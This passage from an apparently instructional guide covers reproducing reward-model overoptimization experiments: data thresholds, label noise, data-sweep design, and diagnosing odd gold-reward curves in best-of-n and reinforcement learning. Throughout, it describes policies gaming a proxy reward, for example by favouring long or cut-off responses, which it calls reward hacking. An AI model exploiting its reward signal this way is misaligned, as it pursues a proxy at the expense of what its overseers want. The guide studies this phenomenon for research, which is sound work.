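With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Their validation loss was barely below 0.693 (log 2), the loss of a model that gives both responses a 50% chance of being preferred. Gold scores at n = 1,000 showed the same pattern. Above 2,000, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

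Larger proxies did not pass the threshold with much less data than smaller ones. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artifact of their setup. The threshold could easily be different for Pythia proxies.

A threshold also makes it harder to find a trend in β. A proxy at chance selects responses at random, so gold reward stays at zero for every n and both α and β are zero. A perfect proxy also has a β near zero, because gold reward keeps rising. If overoptimization occurs between these extremes, β must rise before it falls as the data increase. This may be one reason the published trends are less clean. A student should fit the trend only to data sizes above the threshold and not compute a peak for a proxy near chance, since α/(2β) is then a ratio of two numbers close to zero.

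### Distinct comparisons and repeated ones

A proxy that makes one pass over a larger data set also gets more weight updates. To find out which of the two matters, Gao and colleagues compared three ways of training, averaging over proxy sizes:

| Training data | Comparisons processed | Validation loss | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 2,000 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
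| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 8,000 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 8,000 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The proxies in the last two rows received the same amount of training, but only those with 8,000 distinct comparisons learned much. Repeating the data reduced the loss only 7% as much as adding new data did, and it did not change the gold score. A well-calibrated proxy with a loss of 0.686 can agree with at most 56% of the labels, and one with a loss of 0.655 with at most 64%.

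This control shows that the weakest proxies lacked data, not training steps. The researchers tested only two data sizes, chosen to fall on either side of the threshold, so extra passes over the data could still help at 20,000 comparisons.

*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) gives the two effects separate names. An observation learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples, and an iteration learning curve plots it against training time on a fixed data set. The two often look alike, so the shape of a curve isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

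Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or data. They found only weak evidence for this, mostly in averages over several seeds. Coste and colleagues showed with five seeds that it doesn't hold for individual proxies. A student with a size sweep and a data sweep can test the idea for averages without new runs by plotting gold reward at a fixed n against validation loss for both sweeps together.

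### Peak gold reward from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the effect of data in September 2026. They trained their three Qwen3 proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from the 70-billion-parameter gold model and measured best-of-n up to n = 8,192. For each proxy, they took the highest mean gold gain at any n they tried, and then fitted

peak gold gain = a + b√(log M)

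where M is the number of comparisons. Each fit used ten values of M, evenly spaced in √(log M). They compared this formula with three others that also have two coefficients:

| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | R² for √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Deterministic | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Sampled | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
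| 1.7 billion | Sampled | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Deterministic | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the two fits did not differ significantly, and with sampled labels log M fitted slightly better. For both larger proxies with deterministic labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

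R² can hardly distinguish these two formulas, because √(log M) is nearly linear in log M over this range. If gold gain followed one formula exactly, the other would still fit the ten points with an R² of 0.998. Even at 3 million comparisons, ten times the largest data set, their predictions would differ by only about 9% of the rise in gold gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

The formula describes only the peak, so it also does not show how α and β change. Under the best-of-n form, many pairs of coefficients give the same peak height. The earlier example curve with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 peaks at n ≈ 147, while a curve with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1125 reaches the same height at n ≈ 3,300. Two data sizes could therefore have the same peak height but very different curves.

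### Where the bound comes from

The formula comes from an upper limit on the gold gain of any policy. The proof uses a simplified model with these assumptions:

- There is a large pool of possible responses, and their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
- A prompt makes each response in the pool a suitable answer with probability p, independently of its reward.
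- Whoever picks the pairs to label knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come later.
- The initial policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward.

One limit on the gain is σ√(2·KL), from the argument given earlier. The other comes from the data:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. Because rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
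3. For a given prompt, at most about 2pM of the labelled responses are suitable. The best a policy can do is choose the best of these.
4. The expected maximum of k draws from the normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log k) above its mean.

Aouad and colleagues combine the two limits into

gold gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

which, apart from constants, is √(min(log M, KL)).

They also show that a policy can come close to this limit. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and KL are large. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same result for large M.

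The independence assumption is the main weakness, because it rules out generalization. The test prompts in the experiment were new, so the proxies had presumably not been trained on the test responses. Taken literally, the model then predicts no gain. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts, but they do not estimate it.

The amount of data at which the limit stops rising depends strongly on p. Best-of-8,192 has a KL of 8.0 nats. If p were 1, log(1 + 2pM) would exceed this at about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would not raise the limit. The data would remain the tighter limit up to 300,000 comparisons only if p were below about 0.005. The limit also has log p inside the square root, whereas the fitted formula has a free constant a outside it. The theory is therefore a good reason to try a slowly growing function of M,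 but it does not predict this particular fit.

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less serious. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores for all four prompts they checked were skewed toward low values, one quite strongly, but the formula still fitted well.

### Three quantities that grew together

The training setup raises another problem. Aouad and colleagues made one pass over the data, with 600 comparisons in each update and 300 comparisons for each prompt. They do not list the number of updates for each data size, but these settings imply it:

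| Comparisons | Prompts | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,800 | 16 | 8 |
| 38,400 | 128 | 64 |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

If this inference is right, the proxy with the smallest data set was trained for only one update. AdamW's first update moves each weight by about the learning rate, here 10⁻⁵, almost regardless of gradient size. The result may therefore reflect the small size of that update rather than a limit on what a model can learn from 600 comparisons.

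Undertraining could also affect the choice between formulas. If the gold gain is too low at the smallest data sizes, the curve rises more steeply at first and looks more bent, which favors √(log M) over log M. Refitting without the smallest sizes would be a simple check. A control with repeated data, like the one from 2022, would be better, but the paper does not report one.

The learning rate may have favored the larger data sets as well. The researchers chose it in pilot runs with 75,000 comparisons and used it for every size. Viering and Loog (2021) warn in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that the best training settings can depend strongly on the amount of data, so tuning once gives a worse curve than tuning at each size.

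### Label noise

Wrong labels reduce what a proxy can learn from each comparison. Suppose that each label has a probability ε of being flipped, regardless of the pair. The labels' average tilt toward the better response then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and the number of comparisons needed to detect a weak tilt grows by

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

At ε = 0.25 this factor is 4, so the 46,000 comparisons of Coste and colleagues would be equivalent to about 11,500 clean ones. At ε = 0.35, a rate they also tried, the factor is 11. These factors are approximate, because flips do more harm when the clean labels are easy to predict.

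The 25% rate has a precedent in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced the simulation kit of that name. The paper flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels from simulated annotators and ran best-of-n against the resulting reward models. Win rates kept rising without flipped labels. The lowest rate at which they rose and then fell was 25%, and overoptimization grew roughly in step with the rate. Using several different simulated annotators had much less effect than flipping labels.

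Held-out accuracy may not reveal that the gold curve has changed from rising to falling. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference data sets in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and the researchers conclude that noise has little effect until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. This reading is generous because a model that drops from 70% accuracy to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its margin over chance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar drop with 25% random noise, from 0.843 to 0.804 on the RewardBench benchmark.

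Shen and colleagues also found that noise makes reward models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities toward 50%. The gaps between proxy scores therefore shrink, so in PPO a given KL penalty becomes stronger relative to the proxy reward. Runs at different noise levels are easier to compare with the penalty set to zero.

Sampling changed 33.6% of the labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. These changes probably did less harm than random flips at the same rate would have, because most of them were for close pairs. Peak gold reward still followed √(log M) fairly well, though R² fell from 0.97–0.99 to about 0.95–0.96. The researchers suggest that more comparisons may be needed before the noise averages out.

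According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), noise in real preference data also depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Its estimates of the share of noisy labels in public data sets range from very low to nearly 50%.

### Designing a data sweep

Sensible sizes for a class are 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons. They start just above the threshold reported in 2022, and each is double the last, which suits a trend that is roughly linear in log M. Sampling the 80,000 responses for the largest set takes about 4.4 A100 hours at the rate Coste and colleagues reported. An extra proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons would show whether the threshold also exists in the student's setup, but it should be excluded when fitting the trend.

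The subsets should be nested, so that the 5,000 comparisons include the 2,500, and so on. Viering and Loog describe this option, and *Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification* (2023) uses it for image classifiers. If every size had its own random sample, an unusually good or bad sample could look like an effect of size. With nested subsets, neighboring sizes share half of their data or more, which removes part of this noise from the comparison. The code only has to shuffle the comparisons once for each seed:

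```python
import numpy as np

# pairs: list of labelled comparisons; seed: a different integer per repeat
sizes = [2500, 5000, 10000, 20000, 40000]
order = np.random.default_rng(seed).permutation(len(pairs))
subsets = {M: [pairs[i] for i in order[:M]] for M in sizes}
```

The drawback of nesting is that an unusual set of early comparisons affects every size, so each seed needs its own shuffle. If the largest subset contains all the available comparisons, every seed trains on the same data at that size, and the spread between seeds will be too small. Collecting a few thousand extra comparisons reduces this problem.

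The rule for forming pairs should stay the same across data set sizes, because otherwise the experiment would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of size. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies data in which the preferred response is the best of N samples. A large N makes each comparison more informative, which helps when labels are scarce, but it narrows the range of responses in the proxy's training data, so a smaller N is often better when labels are plentiful.

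To separate data from training steps, the student can train each size in two ways, shown here for batches of 32:

| Comparisons | Updates in one pass | Passes needed for 1,250 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 156 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 313 | 4 |
| 20,000 | 625 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 1,250 | 1 |

As in the 2026 experiment, the one-pass proxies trained on more data also received more updates, so their gold curves mix the two effects. The proxies with 1,250 updates differ only in how many distinct comparisons they were trained on. If both sets of gold curves show the same trend, the trend comes from the amount of data. If the trend is much weaker with equal updates, the small one-pass proxies were undertrained.

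With a constant learning rate, one run over 40,000 comparisons produces all five one-pass proxies as checkpoints. Four more runs complete the other column, so each seed takes five runs of equal length. This shortcut does not work if the learning rate decays, because a mid-run checkpoint has not completed the decay. All the proxies can share the existing best-of-n pool.

Sixteen passes may be too many, since a proxy can start to memorize its comparisons. The student should record the loss on held-out pairs after every pass. If the loss rises, the checkpoint with the lowest loss is a fairer measure of what a proxy can learn from that much data, although the number of updates will no longer be equal across proxies. A student who can't run the full grid can repeat the 2022 control with three proxies: 2,500 comparisons for one pass, the same 2,500 for four passes, and 10,000 for one pass.

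The batch size listed in a published paper may not be the number of comparisons used per update. Coste and colleagues list a batch size of 32 but report 359 steps per epoch. With 46,000 comparisons, that implies about 128 per update, perhaps because they used several GPUs. A student who used a batch size of 32 would make about four times as many updates from the same data.

The analysis can follow the size sweep, with x = log₂(M/10,000), so that each slope is the change per doubling of the data. Proxies from one seed share comparisons and sometimes a training run, so their errors are not independent. The student should therefore fit a slope for each seed and compute the interval from the spread of those slopes. For error bars at individual sizes, *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) estimates one variance parameter from all the runs in a learning curve, because a variance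 estimated from a few runs is very uncertain.

With three seeds, only large changes in the coefficients will be detectable. If β varies between seeds as much as it did in the earlier three-size example, and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the total change in β from 2,500 to 40,000 comparisons would be about ±0.15. The raw curves should again be more informative than the coefficients, so the plot of gold reward at n = 256 against M belongs first in the report.

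Students also can't expect to distinguish log M from √(log M). Between 2,500 and 40,000 comparisons, a straight-line fit of one against the other has an R² above 0.999, and even √M against log M has an R² of 0.96. The slope per doubling of M describes the data without favoring any of the three formulas.

One more proxy would let the label-noise experiment test whether flipping 25% of the labels only reduces the effective amount of data. If it does, 40,000 noisy comparisons should give about the same gold curve as 10,000 clean ones when both proxies get the same number of updates. If the noisy proxy's curve falls more steeply, the flips have an effect beyond the loss of data, and a student should not treat noisy runs as a substitute for small data sets.

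## When the curve is noisy or has the wrong shape

Small runs often give a gold curve that does not rise once and then fall. Some of these curves come from mistakes or too little data, which a student can fix. Others are correct measurements of a proxy whose errors differ from those of the 2022 proxies. A student can rarely tell the two kinds apart from the plot alone, but a few quick checks of the saved scores and responses are usually enough.

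### Single prompts follow no clean curve

The full list of scores for the riddle from Gao and colleagues shows that even the original study has no clean trend on a single prompt:

| n | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 to 1,000 | 3,000 to 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gold score | −0.52 | −0.02 | 0.48 | −0.15 | −0.34 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

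The gold score rises, falls and rises again. Fitting the best-of-n form to gold scores up to n = 1,000, measured relative to the score at n = 1, gives α = 1.04, β = 0.43 and a peak at n ≈ 11. Adding the three larger values of n changes the fit to α = 0.29 and β = 0.01, which puts the peak at an n far too large to sample.

An average over too few prompts has the same problem in a milder form. You can check for this by splitting the prompts randomly into two halves and drawing a curve for each. A dip in only one half is probably noise, which you can fix by adding prompts. A dip in both halves more likely comes from the proxy or the scoring code. Because both halves use the same proxy, the dip could still be specific to that proxy.

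### Reading the shape from the ranks

A best-of-n curve depends only on the mean gold reward at each proxy rank, so it helps to look at the ranks directly. This code uses the `proxy` and `gold` arrays from the best-of-n section:

```python
import numpy as np

g = gold - gold.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True)
ranked = np.take_along_axis(g, proxy.argsort(axis=1), axis=1)
N = ranked.shape[1]
gain2 = ranked.mean(axis=0) @ np.arange(N) * 2 / (N * (N - 1))
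edges = [0] + [N - N // 2**k for k in range(1, 8)] + [N]
bins = [ranked[:, a:b].mean() for a, b in zip(edges, edges[1:])]
```

`gain2` is the gold gain at n = 2, which is positive when gold scores correlate positively with proxy ranks. `bins` holds the mean gold reward of the bottom half of responses by proxy rank, then of the next quarter, the next eighth and so on up to the top 1%.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four possible shapes. A slightly modified version of its test uses these two quantities:

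| Gain at n = 2 | Mean gold reward among the top ranks | Shape of the best-of-n curve |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Rising | Rises throughout |
| Positive | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Negative | Rising | Falls, then recovers |
| Negative | Falling | Falls from the start |

The paper uses the slope at the lowest ranks instead of the gain at n = 2. That slope can be negative even for a curve that rises from n = 1 onward, so `gain2` is the better test.

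The table also assumes that mean gold reward changes direction at most once across the ranks. Curves with two turning points are unusual but possible, so the paper's theorem is too general in allowing only one for any bounded reward. For example, if mean gold reward at proxy quantile u is u² − 1.5u²⁰ + 1.7u²⁰⁰, its average rises from 0.27 at n = 1 to 0.46 at n = 5, falls to 0.23 at n = 50, and rises again to 0.94 at n = 1,000.

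Several of these shapes appeared in the paper's own small runs, which followed the design of Coste and colleagues. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter Pythia proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels flipped, and four seeds each. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Many curves rose and then fell, more clearly with flipped labels and with fewer comparisons. Others fell from the start, and a few fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. The training pairs and the evaluation prompts came from the same set of 1,000 prompts, so anyone copying the design should split the prompts into training and evaluation sets before training.

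### Gold reward never rises

A flat curve usually means the proxy performs near chance, the scoring code is wrong, or the policy has hardly moved. For best-of-n, the quickest test is to compare the agreement between proxy and gold on pairs drawn from the evaluation pool with the proxy's accuracy on held-out pairs from training.

If both are near 50%, the proxy has learned almost nothing. It may have been trained on fewer comparisons than the threshold described earlier, or with a bad learning rate. The learning rate is the less likely cause if it is near the usual 10⁻⁵, because Aouad and colleagues found that reward model training worked from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵.

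If held-out accuracy is 60% but agreement in the pool is 50%, the scoring is probably wrong. Typical mistakes are using a different prompt template, reading the score from a padding token, and saving scores in a different order from the responses. Rescoring ten responses one at a time will expose most of these.

According to the Gaussian simulation, a proxy with 60% agreement should raise gold reward by about 0.55 within-prompt standard deviations at n = 16, and one with 52% agreement by only 0.11.

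Sometimes the curve is nearly flat because there is little to gain. Selecting the best of n by gold score instead of proxy score gives the upper limit for any proxy on the same pool. If the gold-selected curve is also nearly flat in pooled units, the policy's answers to each prompt are too alike, and the student needs a different policy or more open-ended prompts.

In reinforcement learning, a flat gold curve often means that the policy's KL from the initial policy is too small. At 0.01 nats, the gold reward can rise by at most about 0.14 standard deviations, even with a perfect proxy. The fix is to train longer, raise the learning rate or lower the KL penalty.

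### Gold reward rises and never falls

If the curve shows no decline, the run may have stopped too early, or the proxy may be too good for a decline to appear at a feasible n. The rank bins help distinguish these cases. If mean gold reward is lower in the top bins than in the bins just below, a larger n should show the decline. If it is still rising in the top 1%, sampling a few times as many responses probably will not help, and switching to a weaker proxy is a better use of compute.

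Some imperfect proxies never cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy whose score is always the gold score plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n never lowers gold reward.

More worryingly, the proxy and the gold model may share errors because they come from the same pretrained family. The gold curve then keeps rising while the responses get worse. The test is to score the winners at several values of n with a reward model from another family. If that model's curve falls and the gold curve does not, the gold model is a poor choice for this proxy.

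Overoptimization can still be visible when the policy, proxy and gold models share a family. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used only OPT models, with 1.3 billion parameters each for the policy and proxy and 6.7 billion for the gold model. They ran PPO for 15 epochs on Alpaca instructions with three seeds. Under standard PPO, gold reward rose and then fell as KL grew. Taking the lowest of three reward scores, either from separate models or from three output heads on one model, reduced the decline. This is evidence that the general shape appears in another model family, but the paper did not fit either published formula.

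With mathematics problems, a program can check each final answer against the known one, so the gold measure shares no errors with the proxy. The student samples solutions from a weak model, trains a classifier on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and uses it to choose the best of n on other problems. The share of correct answers often rises and then falls as n grows. Because this gold measure is either 0 or 1, the student needs to divide the coefficients by the standard deviation of correctness before comparing them with published values.

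### Gold reward falls from the start

For best-of-n, the first point to check is n = 2. The gold gain there is half the average gold gap between two responses, counting the gap as positive when the proxy picks the better one and negative otherwise. A proxy can therefore be right on 55% of pairs and still lower gold reward, if the gaps are much larger on the pairs it gets wrong. If sorting pairs by gap size shows that the proxy is wrong mainly on the largest gaps, the drop in gold reward is a real property of the proxy. If it is wrong on most pairs of every size, the cause is more likely a reversed sign or swapped labels.

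Length is the first exploitable feature to suspect. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. To measure the effect of length, the student can select the longest of n responses instead of the one with the highest proxy score, and plot gold reward for both. If the two curves are nearly the same, the proxy has probably learned little beyond length. The original curve should stay in the report because this is a finding about the proxy. Training another proxy on pairs of responses with similar lengths would test the explanation.

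In reinforcement learning, the rise may have happened before the first checkpoint. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO, shows how hard early points are to interpret:

| Step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

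The apparent immediate drop in accuracy, at almost no KL, could be noise, because with 84 examples each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Training clearly did harm overall. On 320 held-out examples, it turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. Responses also grew by 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon.

The KL values are more suspect. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can change by at most √(KL/2). At 0.00725 nats per response, accuracy could differ from the initial policy's by at most 6 percentage points, and could change by at most about 8 points between steps 15 and 45. The measured drop is 17 points. Sampling noise could explain part of the difference, but more likely the training program logged KL per token. For a 300-token response, 0.00725 nats per token is about 2 nats in total, which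 allows a drop of any size.

Students can apply the same inequality to their own logs. They can also plot gold reward against proxy reward, which leaves out KL. If that curve rises and falls normally but the curve against d does not, the problem is probably the KL estimate. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike on this kind of plot, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

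### Gold reward drops off a cliff

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can collapse into repeating the same phrases. In best-of-n, a cliff usually has the same cause as in the simulation with 1% exploits.

The best check is to read 20 responses from each side of the drop. To find where the change begins, it helps to compare three measurements with their values for the initial policy: the share of four-word sequences that repeat within a response, the share of responses that reach the token limit, and the number of distinct responses.

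Broken text may also be unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so its gold scores could be too low or too high. To test this, the student can take 100 ordinary responses, repeat the last sentence of each ten times, and score both versions. If the versions with the repetition don't score clearly lower, gold reward has stopped measuring quality where broken text is common. The student should then end the fit at the KL where such text becomes common, judging this from the text and not from the gold scores.

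Averages can hide some of these changes. Wolf and colleagues also standardized the proxy and gold scores and compared their full distributions. The distance between the distributions fell early in training and rose again at high KL, with the fastest rise in the first round of their iterated experiment. A histogram of gold scores at each checkpoint is a simple version of this check that would show whether every response got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

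A steep fall in gold reward can also be real rather than a sign of a bug, because steepness depends on the task. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against rubrics (checklists of what a good answer contains) and measured gold reward on a different benchmark. In a medical run, gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell about 3 points while proxy reward rose to 72%. On science questions, gold reward fell 22 points within 600 steps under the same method.

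### Gold reward falls and then recovers

A recovery at the largest values of n is often noise, because those points depend on only a few responses per prompt. The split into halves will usually show whether it is. If both halves recover, mean gold reward should also rise again near the top of the rank bins. Repeating the measurement with new proxy seeds then shows whether the recovery is specific to one proxy or comes from the setup.

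*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this pattern "reward grokking" but does not determine its cause. If winners' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error at the right-hand end would be about 0.035 with 800 prompts, so prompt noise alone is unlikely to explain a large upturn there.

In reinforcement learning, a curve can appear to recover because of how the points are joined. KL sometimes falls during training, so joining the points in order of KL mixes early and late checkpoints. Joining them in order of training step avoids this.

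Retraining the proxy produces another kind of recovery. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated experiment, the best design reset the policy to its initial weights in each of four rounds and trained the proxy on all labels collected so far. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and the gains became small after about three rounds. Every design they tried still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round.

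Having more labels explains only part of the improvement. Versions that kept the proxy's training set at a constant size also avoided the first round's collapse beyond 200 nats, though they did less well than versions that used all the labels. Starting the policy in a new round from a mix of its old initial weights and its optimized ones also improved results on average, but the most badly overoptimized seeds did not recover.

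If a student retrains the proxy partway through the experiment, the points before and after belong to different proxies, so each round needs its own curve and coefficients.

### Gold reward jumps between neighboring checkpoints

Neighboring points on a best-of-n curve share most of their responses, so large jumps between them suggest a bug, such as using different prompts for each n or treating missing scores as zeros.

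Jumps are more common in reinforcement learning, where every checkpoint generates new responses. Evaluating one checkpoint twice shows how much of the variation is evaluation noise. With 500 prompts and a standard error of 0.045 per evaluation, the two results should differ by less than about 0.12 in 19 cases out of 20. If neighboring checkpoints differ by no more than the repeated evaluations do, the student needs more evaluation prompts. If they differ by much more, the policy is changing abruptly, and a lower learning rate or larger batches should help.

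Prompts that are too hard for the policy can also make training unstable. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems. The small models rarely solved the hardest problems, so these gave little useful signal, and the reward curves were volatile. Removing the two hardest of five difficulty levels raised accuracy from 18.7% to 21.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but made almost no difference at 3 billion. Their reward was based on correct answers and formatting, not a learned proxy, so the result is evidence about unstable training, not overoptimization. It is still a good reason to leave out prompts that a small policy almost never answers sensibly.

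### The proxy itself stops rising

In best-of-n, adding a response never lowers the maximum, so the average proxy score of the winners cannot fall as n grows. A falling proxy curve always means there is a bug. A flat stretch can be harmless if the policy keeps producing the same top-scoring response.

A reinforcement learning run has more ways to stall:

- The KL penalty may cancel further proxy gains. Proxy reward and KL then level off together, and a run with a smaller penalty should go further.
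- The policy may produce nearly identical responses to each prompt. In GRPO and RLOO, responses with equal scores give no training signal at all. The spread of proxy scores within each group will show this.
- The learning rate may have decayed too far. A longer run with a slower decay tests that explanation.
- The policy may have overfitted its training prompts, in which case proxy reward still rises on those prompts but not on held-out ones.

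If gold and proxy reward fall together, optimization has failed, and it would be wrong to call the result overoptimization. The student should fit only the part of the run before proxy reward starts to fall, and report having done so.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a student samples 256 responses to each of 200 prompts, with a limit of 256 tokens per response (the numbers in this example are invented). The gold curve peaks early and then drops steeply:

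| n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.45 |

Fitting the best-of-n form gives α = 0.89 and β = 0.56. The fit misses the first point, which is the most precisely measured, by 0.10. The measured curve also returns to zero at about 1.5 times the d of its peak, while the formula always puts that return at 2 times.

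The student first splits the prompts into halves. Both show the same drop, so noise is not the cause. The rank bins come next, together with the share of responses that reached the token limit:

| Proxy rank (256 = highest score) | Mean gold reward | Responses cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | −0.35 | 1% |
| 129–192 | 0.28 | 2% |
| 193–224 | 0.48 | 4% |
| 225–240 | 0.58 | 8% |
| 241–248 | 0.49 | 16% |
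| 249–252 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 253–254 | −0.29 | 50% |
| 255–256 | −0.65 | 64% |

Only 4% of responses hit the length limit, but they make up most of the top-ranked ones. The proxy favors long responses, and the longest ones stop mid-sentence, which the gold model penalizes heavily. Held-out accuracy did not show the problem because so few training pairs contained a cut-off response.

Removing these responses from the pool takes seconds and tests the explanation:

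| n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, finished responses only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The curve no longer has a cliff, and the fit gives α = 0.72 and β = 0.15. The token limit accounted for nearly three quarters of the original β.

The filtered curve should not be the final result, because it describes a policy that always finishes its answers, and the student's policy does not. The proper fix is to sample a new pool with a limit of 512 tokens, create new comparisons and retrain the proxy. If the new curve matches the filtered one within its error, then the token limit caused the cliff in the first curve, which was measured correctly but on a policy whose answers were sometimes cut off. Gold reward then levels off between n = 32 and n = 128, with no clear decline.

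### Reporting a failed reproduction

If a repair makes a problem disappear, the problem was in the experiment. An unexpected shape that remains after the checks and recurs with new prompts and new proxy seeds is a departure from the published form. Many small runs can't be classified either way because they end too early or have too few prompts, and the report should call them inconclusive.

| Result after the checks | Status | Suitable wording |
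|---|---|---|
| Proxy agrees with gold on 51% of pairs | Failed experiment | "The proxy was near chance, so this run does not test the formulas." |
| Gold reward still rising at the largest n | Inconclusive | "We found no peak up to n = 256." |
| Proxy and gold reward fall together | Failed optimization | "Training became unstable after step 2,000, and we exclude later checkpoints." |
| Cliff disappears with a higher token limit | Artifact of the setup | "The drop came from cut-off responses. We show both curves." |
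| Steep fall in both halves and in four of five seeds | Departure from the published form | "Gold reward fell faster than the best-of-n form allows. The fifth seed showed no decline." |
| Recovery in one seed only | Unexplained | "One proxy recovered at large n. We did not find the cause." |

The report should include failed runs, at least in an appendix, each with its original plot, the suspected cause and the check that supported it. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the student fixed a fault or kept changing the setup until the expected curve appeared. The student should also run the same checks on curves that look right, because a token limit can bend a curve into the expected shape as easily as it can create a cliff.

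The student should exclude runs only by a rule that does not depend on the gold curve, such as a minimum proxy accuracy or a maximum share of cut-off responses. The report should include the rule, the number of runs it removed, and the result with those runs added back. If the student thought of the rule only after seeing the curves, they should say so in the report. In that case, the fairest test of the explanation is a fresh seed or a new set of prompts.
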